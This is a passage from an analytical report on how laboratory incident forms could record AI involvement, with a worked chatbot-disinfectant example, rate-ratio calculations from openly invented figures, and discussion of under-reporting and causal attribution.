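**Product.** A product's name alone may not identify what went wrong, because developers keep changing their products. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of AI devices for radiology in which 44.9 per cent had received software updates. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* describes how drug-safety reports deal with a similar problem by including the batch number. A chatbot user may not be able to see its version, but the developer could work it out from the date and time of the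 question.

The form should ask whether the AI's advice was used, because harmful advice often is not. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics, which found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation. A form that recorded only the model's involvement would not distinguish these from the rest.

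The form should ask what independent source, if any, someone used to check the AI output, because knowing that a person looked at it is not enough. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite, systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. Comparing a disinfection time with the product label is a real check, but asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is a weak one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends human authorisation at safety-critical stages of automated work, and this item would show whether anyone had given it.

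**Records.** The reporter only has to say who holds the conversation or log. NIH's draft template doesn't allow attachments, but NIH may ask for more information after reviewing a report. A laboratory that saved the conversation on the first day could then supply it. Logs still need a written account beside them because, according to *Algorithmovigilance*, automatic logs can be hard to interpret and lack context about where an error happened. For example, a robot's log might record the volume it dispensed without showing that somebody had filled the wrong bottle.

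**Benefit.** In most of the reports in Pennsylvania's sample, AI had prevented or detected a problem, for example by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. In a few it had caused or contributed to one, as when a new program sent so many notifications that staff were slow to notice an urgent finding. An analyst who only counted "AI incidents" would have concluded nearly the opposite, that AI usually caused the problem. The reporter should also explain how AI helped, since detection doesn't always prevent harm. In several Pennsylvania cases, software warned that a patient was about to get out of bed, but nobody reached the patient before they fell.

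### A separate judgement about cause

All seven questions concern facts that a reporter can often supply within a day. The investigator should answer a separate question after the root-cause analysis: "Did the AI system's output or action help to cause the incident?" The options would be "yes", "no" and "could not determine", with space for an explanation.

Existing templates address cause at different stages. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the European Commission's draft form for serious AI incidents includes a question about the likely cause at the start but leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD's framework distinguishes direct from contributing causes from the outset. Sidhu and colleagues' own template covers only systems that "may have contributed", so a reporter has to suspect the AI before entering it. A laboratory form should also include systems the reporter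 doesn't suspect, but it could borrow their instruction to describe what the system did and avoid causal explanations.

The separation would fit the forms that laboratories already use or may soon use. On NIH's template, the seven questions could go in Part 2, alongside the agent and the type of incident, and the judgement about contribution could go in Part 4, alongside the root cause. Under the draft policy, the biological safety officer investigates incidents and the IBC reviews them, so they could make the judgement together. In Canada, the seven questions could go in the first notification and the judgement among the root causes in the follow-up report, although laboratories that never mark their investigation as complete would never record the judgement.

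### What counts as AI

A form needs a definition that a tired technician can apply in a few seconds. One possibility is: "Software that has learned from data to produce text, code, designs, predictions or decisions. Do not count software that only follows steps a person wrote, or that only finds existing documents." This could still include software that isn't worth reporting, such as a plate reader, which measures the colour or glow of samples and may fit a calibration curve to data. The back of the form would need examples covering most of the doubtful cases.

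| Case | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A search engine's written summary | Yes, if someone relied on the summary. No, if they opened the manufacturer's page and used that. |
| A protein-design tool | Yes, if it learned from data and helped design the material in the incident. A tool that only solves physical equations does not count. |
| Ordinary robot software | No, if it runs a fixed program that a person wrote. Yes, if AI wrote or changed the program. |
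| A protocol that a colleague wrote with AI | Yes, even if the person at the bench never used AI. |
| An AI translation of a product label | Yes, because a mistranslated dose or time could mislead someone. |
| An instrument that identifies microbes | Yes, if the manufacturer states that it uses machine learning. If nobody can find out, "unknown". |
| A plate reader's calibration curve | No. |

The definition also needs to limit which earlier uses of AI count. A fixed period, like the 30 seconds in the American crash rules, would miss protocols that AI helped write long before the incident, so the limit could depend on the task instead. AI would count if it shaped the instructions, materials, equipment settings or monitoring for the task in which the incident occurred, however long ago. It would not count if it only helped choose the research topic or write the grant application, because including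 such uses would soon make almost every incident qualify.

### The disinfectant example on paper

The near miss with the *Salmonella* flask would probably not reach a regulator, but suppose the university had put the questions on its own incident form, and the saved conversation showed that the researcher had asked about "disinfectant" without naming the product.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Involvement | Yes |
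| Role | Advised on a procedure |
| Product | Name of the chatbot (known); version (unknown); about 3 p.m. the previous day (estimated) |
| Use | Followed it: two minutes in disinfectant |
| Check | Nobody |
| Records | Yes, in the researcher's account |
| Benefit | No; a colleague found live bacteria in a routine waste test |
| AI contribution, added by the investigator | Yes. The researcher followed the answer, but the product needed ten minutes. The question did not name the product, and nobody read the label. |

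The chatbot's answer helped to cause the near miss, although the investigator's "yes" does not mean that the chatbot was at fault. Another laboratory could ask it the same vague question.

The entries would contain much less information if someone had copied the two-minute figure into the written procedure months earlier. The researcher might answer "unknown", and even the procedure's author might no longer have the AI conversation. Laboratories could prevent some of this loss by noting in each procedure which steps came from AI, with the product and date. The note takes a minute to write, and later readers could use it to see which numbers to check.

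### Tick box, structured block or free text

| | Single tick box | Structured block | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the reporter | Seconds | Seconds if AI was not involved, perhaps five minutes if it was | Depends on how much they write |
| What an analyst gets | A count of incidents with AI involvement | Counts by role, product, use and check | An explanation, if the reporter thought to mention AI |
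| Main weakness | Puts a chatbot that misled someone with a camera that raised the alarm | Fixed options can miss new uses | Cases without the right words stay hidden |

The five minutes is a guess that a pilot would have to check. Pennsylvania has chosen free text, and the Patient Safety Authority now tells staff to write "AI" and the product's name in the narrative. This was a sensible way to start because it requires no change to the form, but it depends on staff remembering an instruction from a newsletter article. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. The American device reports have the same weakness, as researchers could not tell from a third of them whether AI had contributed to the problem.

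A combination would work best. Every reporter would answer the involvement question, only those who answered "yes" would answer the rest, and the narrative would have one added prompt to describe what the AI system did. On an online form like Canada's, the extra items could stay hidden until a reporter answered "yes". On NIH's template, they would take up about half a page.

### Is it worth asking?

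The form should ask about AI mainly because nobody can recover the information later. People forget which tool they used, delete conversations and change jobs. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, a speaker named Economou says that health systems have no standard way to detect consistently when AI contributed to an incident or near miss. If laboratories wait five years to start asking, they will have no earlier records for comparison.

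Another reason is that thousands of laboratories may use the same chatbot, while a supervisor's wrong belief about disinfectant usually affects only one. An analyst who received three reports naming the same product could warn other laboratories before anyone fell ill. The analyst could also ask the chatbot the same question many times, in different words, to see how often it gave the wrong answer. This test would be useful even though a chatbot's answers can vary from day to day.

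There are reasonable objections to asking, and some are stronger than others.

**Longer forms could mean fewer reports.** About half of the American biosafety officers who saw disincentives to reporting said difficulty was one of them, and Sidhu and colleagues note that requiring more reporting also makes more work for the people who read the reports. At first, most reporters would answer only one extra question. As AI spreads, more of them will have to answer the full block, so regulators might eventually need to limit it to exposures, high-containment work and cases where somebody suspects that AI mattered.

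A laboratory that let an untrained student work alone may be tempted to blame the software for an incident. The use and check items make that harder because they record what people did with the AI's output. The investigator should also have to explain why the laboratory relied on that output. The opposite danger is that the investigator blames the student for not checking and never reports the product's fault to anyone.

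**Staff may hide AI use that their institution has not approved.** The form should not include a question about whether the use was authorised. An institution could also promise not to discipline anyone for using an unapproved tool if they promptly report the incident, much as the FAA waives penalties for pilots. Some people will still tick "no", however the question is worded, so analysts should treat the number of "yes" answers as a minimum and expect the largest undercount in laboratories that ban chatbots.

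**The answers could reveal trade secrets.** Prompts may contain unpublished sequences or a company's methods, which is a good reason for the laboratory to keep them rather than put them on the form. A product's name is less sensitive, but companies may withhold even a version number, as Tesla has in its crash reports. NIH's redaction rules don't make clear whether institutions could withhold these details, because a chatbot's existence is public but a particular laboratory's use of it may not be. NIH would therefore need to state that institutions must disclose the names and versions of commercially available products. A company could identify its own private model by a code name, as long as it used the same one every time.

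**The label could go out of date.** In a few years, most laboratory work may involve AI somewhere, and an analyst would learn very little from a "yes". The role, use and check items would still distinguish a protocol that someone had verified from one that nobody had read. Regulators could revise the list of roles every few years but should keep the involvement question unchanged, because rewording it would make old and new counts hard to compare.

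The new question may identify too few cases for statistical analysis. Canada recorded 71 exposure incidents in 2024, so if AI had been involved in one in twenty, the question would have identified three or four. But NASA can issue an aviation alert based on one clear report, and one report of AI giving a wrong disinfection time would also justify a warning. Near misses would provide more cases than exposures do, if someone collected them.

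On balance, the case for asking about AI involvement is stronger, mainly because the question adds so little work. The case for the full block is less certain. A trial at a few universities would show whether staff can answer the items, how long they take and whether two people describing the same incident give the same answers. That last test matters because reasonable people may classify the same AI incident differently, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

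### Where the question should sit

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. The design choices it covers include whether a regulator should run the system and how to combine mandatory reporting thresholds with voluntary channels. Laboratories face the same choices, and different bodies control each place where the question about AI could appear.

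| Home for the question | Who could require it | What it would reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 3 | CDC and APHIS | Releases, losses and thefts of select agents | Few near misses |
| NIH's incident template | NIH, as a condition of funding | Incidents in research at NIH-funded institutions | Public reports may discourage honest answers |
| LINC | The Public Health Agency of Canada | Mainly exposures at licensed Canadian laboratories | Most near misses stay in the laboratory |
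| NIH's near-miss centre | NIH could make the operator include the questions, but nobody would have to send a report | Near misses such as the flask | It has not opened, and the draft invites reports only from institutions |
| A separate AI-bio registry | A legislature, or developers, funders and insurers through their own conditions | Possibly companies and hobbyists as well | People must already know or suspect that AI was involved |

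A large advantage of mandatory forms is that everyone who reports has to answer. Institutions would post their NIH reports online, so outsiders could count the answers without waiting for NIH. NIH could add the questions when it finalises the template, and CDC and APHIS could add them when they renew Form 3, whose approval expires in February 2027.

The near-miss centre would be better placed to get candid answers. A researcher is more likely to admit to using an unapproved chatbot if the report will not appear on a public website under the principal investigator's name. But under NIH's draft, institutions could leave out the product or the conversation. The centre would need to explain why it wants these details, and might have to earn some trust first.

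GovAI's proposed registry could cover people whom neither NIH nor the select-agent programme covers. Developers could require some of them to report as a condition of access to high-risk AI models, alongside the biosafety certificates that GovAI proposes. This would not cover the flask incident, since nobody needs a certificate to ask an ordinary chatbot about disinfectant. Insurers and funders could write similar conditions into policies and grants, but a hobbyist without insurance or a grant would still have no duty to report.

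A registry would work better if it collected reports from other systems than if it were one more place to file them. If Form 3, NIH's template, LINC and the near-miss centre all used the same questions about AI, each could forward the reports with a "yes" answer, removing identities where it promises confidentiality. The laboratory would then fill in one form, and nobody would have to decide whether an event was enough of an "AI incident" to belong in the registry. The registry could still accept direct reports from people outside those systems.

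Wherever regulators put the question about AI involvement, the answers will start with what the laboratory recorded on the day of the incident. Universities, hospitals and companies can add the question to their internal incident forms without anyone's permission. NIH could encourage this through the biosafety assurance, a document that institutions would have to get approved at least every four years under the draft policy. NIH already plans to use the assurance to collect information about institutions' biosafety procedures, and could also ask for a copy of the internal incident form.

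## What could be counted and attributed if AI were recorded

Suppose Canada's incident form had included a question about AI in 2024, and laboratories had answered "yes" for 25 of that year's 71 exposure incidents and "no" for the other 46. The total is real, but the AI figures are invented because the form has no such question.

The 25 would be hard to interpret by itself. If laboratories used AI in about a third of their work, about a third of their incidents would involve AI even if it had no effect on safety. The number would also tend to rise as AI spread, even if AI made the work safer. Suppose a group of laboratories would have 100 incidents a year without AI, and AI halves the risk in the work where it is used. If they use AI in 20 per cent of their work, they will have 90 incidents, 10 of which involve AI. If they use it in 80 per cent, they will have 60 incidents, 40 of which involve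 AI, and someone who saw only the AI count would think the danger had quadrupled.

### From a count to a rate ratio

To find out whether incidents are more common in work with AI, an analyst needs to know how much of the work uses it. Call the number of incidents with AI *a*, the number without it *b*, and AI's share of all the work *p*. If the laboratories do *W* hours of work in a year, *pW* of those hours involve AI and (1 − *p*)*W* do not. The two incident rates are *a*/(*pW*) and *b*/((1 − *p*)*W*). Dividing the first by the second gives:

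rate ratio = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*p*/(1 − *p*))

A ratio of 1 means incidents are equally common with and without AI, and a ratio of 2 means they are twice as common with it. The total hours cancel out, so the analyst needs only AI's share of the work. That helps in Canada, where LINC has no data on hours worked.

| Incidents marked "yes" (invented) | Rate ratio if AI was in 35% of the work | Rate ratio if AI was in 20% of the work |
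|---|---|---|
| 25 of 71 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 15 of 71, because reporters missed 10 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The same 25 incidents could mean that AI makes no difference or that work with AI has twice the incident rate. If reporters missed 10 of the 25, the analyst could instead conclude that AI halves the rate or has almost no effect.

The total hours cancel out of the ratio, so it cannot be used to test GovAI's argument that AI will cause more accidents by increasing the amount of biological work. If AI let laboratories run twice as many experiments at the same risk per experiment, incidents would double and the ratio would still be 1.

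### What vaccine researchers learned from the same formula

Epidemiologists have used this arithmetic, which they call the screening method, since 1980 to estimate how well vaccines work, according to *Estimation of COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness against infections and severe outcomes*, a study from Kosovo. They divide the ratio of vaccinated to unvaccinated patients by the same ratio in the population, then subtract the result from 1. The calculation assumes that both groups of patients come from the same population, according to *An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness*. An analyst of laboratory incidents would likewise have to measure AI use in the laboratories that send the reports. This would be difficult with Canada's voluntary reports, because some come from facilities that are exempt from licensing, which a survey of licence holders would miss.

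Germany used the screening method to track the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccines from July 2021 to March 2023. *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness* (Perumal, Schönfeld and Wichmann, 2024) describes the method as quick and practical but suitable only for "rough guidance". Three of the problems it reports would probably recur if the method were applied to AI.

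The first came from patients who went to hospital for something else and tested positive on arrival. Counting them as Covid-19 hospitalisations made the vaccines look less effective than they were, so the researchers counted only people admitted because of Covid-19. They lost many cases because the records often gave no reason for admission. Laboratory incidents have a similar problem, since a chatbot's advice on disinfectant has nothing to do with a mouse bite. An analyst studying such advice could compare only failed disinfections, with and without AI. Counting only the incidents that AI helped to cause would make the ratio too low, because work without AI has no matching category and its count would not be narrowed in the same way.

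Vaccinated people were also more likely to get tested. Once mandatory testing ended for most people, this difference distorted the figures for mild illness so badly that the researchers stopped publishing them. They kept publishing the figures for severe illness, because hospitals still tested every patient. In laboratories, an automated system might record every fault while a technician working by hand reports only a few. It would be fairer to compare events that someone would notice either way, such as bacteria growing in a routine waste test.

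People at high risk were more likely to be vaccinated, and the researchers could not adjust for their illnesses using the German data. AI use could be just as uneven. Suppose half of all laboratory work involves live cultures and leads to 60 incidents, while the other half leads to 10. Suppose also that laboratories use AI in 50 per cent of the culture work and 10 per cent of the rest, and that it has no effect on safety. AI will then be involved in 30 of the culture incidents and one of the others, which makes 31 incidents with AI and 39 without. Laboratories use AI in 30 per cent of all the work, so the rate ratio is 1.9. AI looks dangerous only because people use it more in the riskier work. Calculating the ratio separately for each kind of work gives the correct answer of 1.

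Germany could divide its data this way because it had 1.6 million symptomatic cases with known vaccination status in the first six months of reporting. Even so, the estimates for severe illness in children fluctuated widely because some four-week periods had only one case. Dividing Canada's 71 incidents by type of work and role of AI would soon leave groups of two or three.

### How to measure AI's share of the work

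Existing surveys of AI in research give very different figures. *Elsevier reports*, from Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a survey of 3,200 researchers in which 58 per cent used AI, mainly to find and summarise papers. R&D World reports a 2026 survey of 150 scientists by the software company Sapio Sciences, in which 45 per cent used public AI tools for work through personal accounts. *New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI’s value* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a survey in which only 1 per cent said that AI had value in the wet lab, where people handle liquids and living material.

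Putting these figures into the formula with the invented 25 incidents gives rate ratios of 0.4, 0.7 and 54. The ratios are meaningless because none of the surveys measured the share of laboratory work that involves AI. A researcher who asks a chatbot to summarise one paper a month counts as an AI user, even if the summary never affects an experiment. The Sapio survey also covered mostly commercial settings, such as drug companies, but private industry accounted for only six of Canada's 71 incidents.

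| Way to measure AI use | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of laboratories | Can ask about every kind of use, including chatbots on personal phones | People may estimate badly, and keen AI users may be more likely to reply |
| Question at licence renewal | Every licensed laboratory has to answer | Goes out of date between renewals, and the person who answers may not know what staff use |
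| Project registration with the biosafety committee | Captures planned uses, such as designing a construct | Misses a question that someone asks a chatbot halfway through an experiment |
| Software logs | Give exact counts of robot runs and of sessions on the institution's accounts | Miss personal accounts, and many sessions have nothing to do with laboratory work |
| Same question about comparable work without an incident | Uses one definition of AI for both groups | Takes staff time, and a poor choice of comparison can bias the result |

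The last method, a **case-control design**, is probably the best choice for laboratories. For each incident, the safety officer would pick two similar tasks that went normally, such as the last two times anyone disinfected a flask of the same organism, and ask the same question about AI. Canada's 71 incidents would need 142 comparison tasks. If AI had been involved in 28 of those (20 per cent), the ratio would again be about 2.2. The officers would have to choose the tasks by a fixed rule, because they might otherwise pick the ones they remember best.

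A variant compares people with themselves. McEvoy, Stevenson and colleagues, in *Role of mobile phones in motor vehicle crashes resulting in hospital attendance*, used phone company records to study 456 drivers in Perth, Australia. Drivers had used a phone in the ten minutes before 40 of the 456 crashes (9 per cent), but in 25 of 801 comparable periods of driving during the previous week (3 per cent). The odds of a crash were about four times as high with phone use. Because each driver was compared with themselves, general recklessness could not explain the difference.

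The same design has worked for a common laboratory accident. Fisman, Harris and colleagues interviewed 350 health workers who had injured themselves with needles or other sharps (*Fatigue Increases the Risk of Injury From Sharp Devices in Medical Trainees*, 2007). They compared each worker's fatigue at the time of the injury with how often that person was usually tired during similar work. Fatigue was associated with about three times the injury rate among trainee doctors and medical students, but with no change among other staff. An overall figure for AI's association with incidents could hide a similar difference between beginners and experienced technicians.

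Comparing people with themselves would work for a one-off question to a chatbot, but not for a procedure that AI wrote months ago, because the technician would have followed the same procedure on uneventful days too. To study AI-written procedures, the safety officer would need comparison tasks from people who followed procedures that AI had not written.

### When reporters miss AI involvement

*Tick-borne encephalitis vaccine effectiveness and barriers to vaccination in Germany* reports that 32 per cent of vaccinated patients were misclassified as unvaccinated in routine surveillance data, the kind of error shown in the second row of the rate-ratio table. Laboratories could easily misclassify AI involvement more often, because people usually know whether they have had an injection, but a technician may not know who or what wrote a protocol.

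To estimate the error, investigators could audit a sample of incidents marked "no" or "unknown", asking whoever wrote the instructions whether AI was involved and checking any surviving conversations and logs. If they found that reporters had recognised only 60 per cent of the incidents involving AI, the analyst could divide the 15 "yes" answers by 0.6 to recover the original 25. The audit would miss some cases too, so 25 would still be more likely too low than too high.

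Under-recording AI in incidents distorts the ratio less if AI use is under-recorded to the same degree. Suppose AI is in 35 per cent of the work, but people recognise it only 60 per cent of the time, both after incidents and in a survey. AI's share in the survey will be 21 per cent, and 15 "yes" answers will give the correct ratio of 1.0. If AI were in 20 per cent of the work, the ratio would be 2.0 instead of 2.2. The worst errors come from combining a careful measure of AI use with a careless incident form, or the reverse. Asking the same question in the same words on both would help, though people who fear blame may still be less candid after an accident.

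### How much could be chance

Even if every incident were counted and the underlying risk stayed constant, Canada would have more incidents in some years than others by chance. A rough guide to this variation is the count plus or minus twice its square root, which gives about 54 to 88 for the 71 incidents in 2024. A more exact calculation gives 55 to 90 incidents, or about 53 to 85 per 1,000 licences. The 2023 rate of 61.5 is well within that range, so the rise to 67.5 in 2024 may be due to chance.

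In Tran and colleagues' figures, the rate doubled from 46.4 per 1,000 licences in 2017 to 95.4 in 2018, a jump that chance alone would very rarely produce. The calculation does not show whether laboratories had more accidents or reported more of them. Chance matters much more for smaller groups. For example, the public health sector's 11 incidents in 2024 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 130 to 470 per 1,000 licences.

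The invented ratios for AI would be just as uncertain. With 25 of 71 incidents marked "yes" and AI used in exactly 20 per cent of the work, the ratio of 2.2 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.5. If AI's share of the work were estimated from the 142 comparison tasks instead, the interval would widen to about 1.2 to 4.2. At an earlier stage of adoption, with AI used in 5 per cent of the work and four of the 71 incidents, the ratio would be 1.1 with an interval from 0.4 to 3.1, so AI could be more than halving the risk or tripling it.

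Combining several years of reports would narrow the interval around 2.2. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Exposure Incident Trends in the Public Health Sector* (2026) counts 573 mandatory exposure reports from January 2016 to September 2025. With that many incidents and the same proportions, the interval would be about 1.8 to 2.6. But technicians had no useful chatbot to consult for most of that period, and the products that people use now may be very different in ten years. Combining reports from countries that ask the same question would produce enough cases sooner.

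### Why more near-miss reports can be good news

Collecting near misses would reduce the effect of chance on the counts, but people can easily leave them unreported. The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, and a safety campaign can raise that share in a few months.

Incident reporting rates can be a misleading measure of safety. According to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026), general hospital trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days in the first three months of 2026. The trust with the highest rate is unlikely to have been 14 times as dangerous as the one with the lowest. NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and a high rate may reflect a more open culture.

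In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found no significant association between hospitals' incident reporting rates and their death rates or patient satisfaction. Reporting rates were higher where staff said that their hospital encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told them what had changed as a result, and lower where staff said that it punished the people involved. These correlations were weak, so culture explains only part of the variation. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should judge a hospital's safety by its reporting rate.

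A new reporting system can also change the figures. When England replaced its national system, the average number of fatal incidents recorded each month rose by 128 per cent, while incidents without harm rose by 3 per cent, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026). NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. It suggests that staff were still learning the new system and that fewer people checked the severity ratings before the data became available. If NIH opens its near-miss centre, changes in the first few years of reports will probably reflect people learning to use the system more than changes in laboratory safety.

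These changes affect the rate ratio less. If a campaign doubles the reporting of all near misses, both *a* and *b* double and the ratio stays the same. But if people report a fifth of near misses with AI and only a tenth of the others, the ratio will be twice as high as it should be. This could easily happen just after a laboratory adds a question about AI and holds a training session on it. An analyst could check by looking at events that are harder to overlook, such as failed waste tests and injuries needing treatment. If near-miss reports with AI double while these events stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation.

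### Did AI help to cause this incident?

A rate ratio describes a group of incidents and cannot identify which ones AI caused. Fisman and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of trainees' sharps injuries might not have happened without fatigue, but they cannot identify those injuries. Similarly, if AI caused the incident rate to rise by a factor of 2.2, it would account for about 13 or 14 of the 25 invented incidents. To determine whether AI caused a particular incident, an investigator would still need evidence about that incident.

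The usual approach is a counterfactual test, in which the investigator judges whether the incident would have happened without the AI system's output. In the invented near miss with the *Salmonella* flask, the chatbot recommended two minutes in disinfectant and the label specified ten. The investigator has to work out how long the researcher would have left the flask without the chatbot's advice. If the researcher's notes show that the previous five flasks stood for ten minutes, the near miss probably would not have happened without the chatbot. If those flasks also stood for only two, the chatbot may just have confirmed a bad habit.

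"Without the AI output" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the researcher used no AI or that the AI gave the correct answer. A researcher with no chatbot might have guessed one minute, in which case using AI brought the time slightly closer to the right one. A correct answer from the chatbot would have prevented the near miss. The investigator should record which comparison they made, because a laboratory deciding whether to allow the chatbot needs to know whether it was better off using AI, while a developer deciding whether to fix the product needs to know whether the error mattered.

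The investigator could test some of this by treating two more flasks from the same batch with disinfectant from the same bottle, one for two minutes and one for ten. If bacteria survive only in the two-minute flask, the short time was enough to explain the failure. If they survive in both, the disinfectant may have been too old or too dilute.

### Several causes at once

The near miss with the flask had at least three causes: the researcher didn't name the product, the chatbot gave a time without asking which product it was, and nobody read the label. Correcting any one of them might have prevented it, so all three pass the counterfactual test. It makes no sense to assign each a third of the responsibility, or to stop counting the event as a human error because it also counts as an AI error. Canadian laboratories already cite more than two causes for a typical exposure, and AI contribution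 should be added to that list.

The test can also fail to find a cause. Suppose the disinfectant had expired, so that the bacteria would have survived even the correct ten minutes. They would also have survived two minutes in fresh disinfectant. An investigator who considered each fault separately would find that the near miss would have happened without it, and might conclude that neither fault mattered. The investigator can avoid this mistake by asking whether each fault would have been enough by itself to cause the near miss. Here both would have been, so the laboratory needs to correct both.

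When over-reliance on automation contributes to an accident, the investigator should look beyond the last person who could have caught the error. If a chatbot gives the right disinfection time in 49 answers out of 50, a researcher who checks every answer against the label will usually find nothing wrong, and many people will eventually stop checking. The failure to check is a cause of the accident, and so is a working arrangement that depends on someone staying alert for a rare mistake. The investigator should find out whether the label was within reach, how confident the answer sounded, how much time the researcher had, and whether colleagues still checked. If nobody did, printing the correct time on the disinfectant bottle in large figures would probably help more than retraining one person.

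### What logs can and cannot prove

A saved conversation can show what the researcher asked, what the chatbot answered and when. A robot's log can show which commands it received. Neither proves that a person read the answer, believed it or would have acted differently without it. Finding no relevant conversation in the institution's account doesn't rule out AI involvement, since the researcher may have used a personal account.

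It can be hard to tell whether someone used a phone or chatbot before or after an incident. In the phone study, about half the drivers had used their phones after crashing, often to call their families, so an error of a few minutes in the estimated crash time could make one of those calls look like a cause. McEvoy and colleagues compared the phone records with ambulance records, medical records and the drivers' own accounts. If a driver remembered making one call after the crash and the records showed a single call just before it, they assumed that the estimated crash time was wrong. Similarly, a researcher who finds a failed flask may ask a chatbot how long the treatment should have lasted, and an investigator who doesn't know exactly when the treatment began could mistake that question for the source of the error.

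Repeating the original question to the chatbot shows how common the error is. Asking it to explain its earlier answer is less useful, because the explanation is new text and, even if plausible, may not describe how the chatbot arrived at that answer. If the chatbot never answers "two minutes" again, the investigator should check whether the developer has changed the product and whether the researcher left out part of the conversation.

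### Cause is not the same as blame

To decide who is legally responsible for an event, a court or regulator may need to consider what duties each person or company had, whether they took reasonable care, what warnings they gave and what a contract says, as well as what caused the event. The chatbot's answer could be a cause of the near miss even if its developer broke no law. The university could be at fault for having no written disinfection procedure, even if this researcher would have ignored one. A laboratory can also break a rule without causing harm, for example by disinfecting a flask for less time than its biosafety committee approved, if the flask turns out to be sterile.

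Mixing the two questions makes the evidence worse. McEvoy and colleagues did not ask drivers whether they had been holding the phone during the crash trip, because handheld use was illegal and they doubted drivers would answer truthfully, and because the hospitals had legal concerns. They had to rely on whether the car contained a hands-free device, a much weaker measure. A laboratory that banned chatbots would have the same difficulty getting truthful answers about their use.

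When an investigator answers "yes" to whether AI contributed, the form should therefore include a printed statement that this is not a finding of fault. A lawyer may still request the form, so investigators should describe what happened and how sure they are, and leave words such as "negligent" to others. They will also need the form's "could not determine" option. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the route of exposure was unknown for 11 of the 36 people who developed a confirmed or suspected infection from 2016 to 2024. If investigators often cannot determine how someone was exposed, they will sometimes be unable to determine whether a chatbot's advice contributed.

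### What a few cases can teach

One well-described case is enough to prove that a particular failure can happen. If the flask incident were real, it would show that researchers don't always check a chatbot's advice against the label, and that a routine waste test can catch the mistake. Both would be true however many other flasks were treated correctly, and the second might persuade a laboratory without such a test to start one.

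Two or three cases can reveal a pattern that the people involved could not see. Suppose three laboratories report that a chatbot gave the wrong disinfection time, and in all three conversations the researcher had left out the product's name. That suggests making the chatbot ask for the name before it answers, a change the developer could test the same day. Reports of successful conversations would help show whether the missing name explains the errors, because researchers may leave it out just as often when the answer is right.

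A small collection of reports will overrepresent dramatic events and careful reporters, and it will miss most of the accidents that AI prevented. It cannot show whether laboratories should use more AI or less, but people can still act on many hazards if the reports are detailed enough.

Someone has to read the reports, though, because counting words can obscure important incidents. In Tran and colleagues' analysis of the Canadian reports from 2024, the most common word in descriptions of equipment incidents was "autoclave", a machine that sterilises with pressurised steam. Most of the laboratories that mentioned an autoclave did so only to confirm that they had used one, but in one incident someone was exposed to waste that had not been properly autoclaved. Any laboratory that hears about that incident can promptly test its own waste, even though a single report can't show how often sterilisation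 fails.
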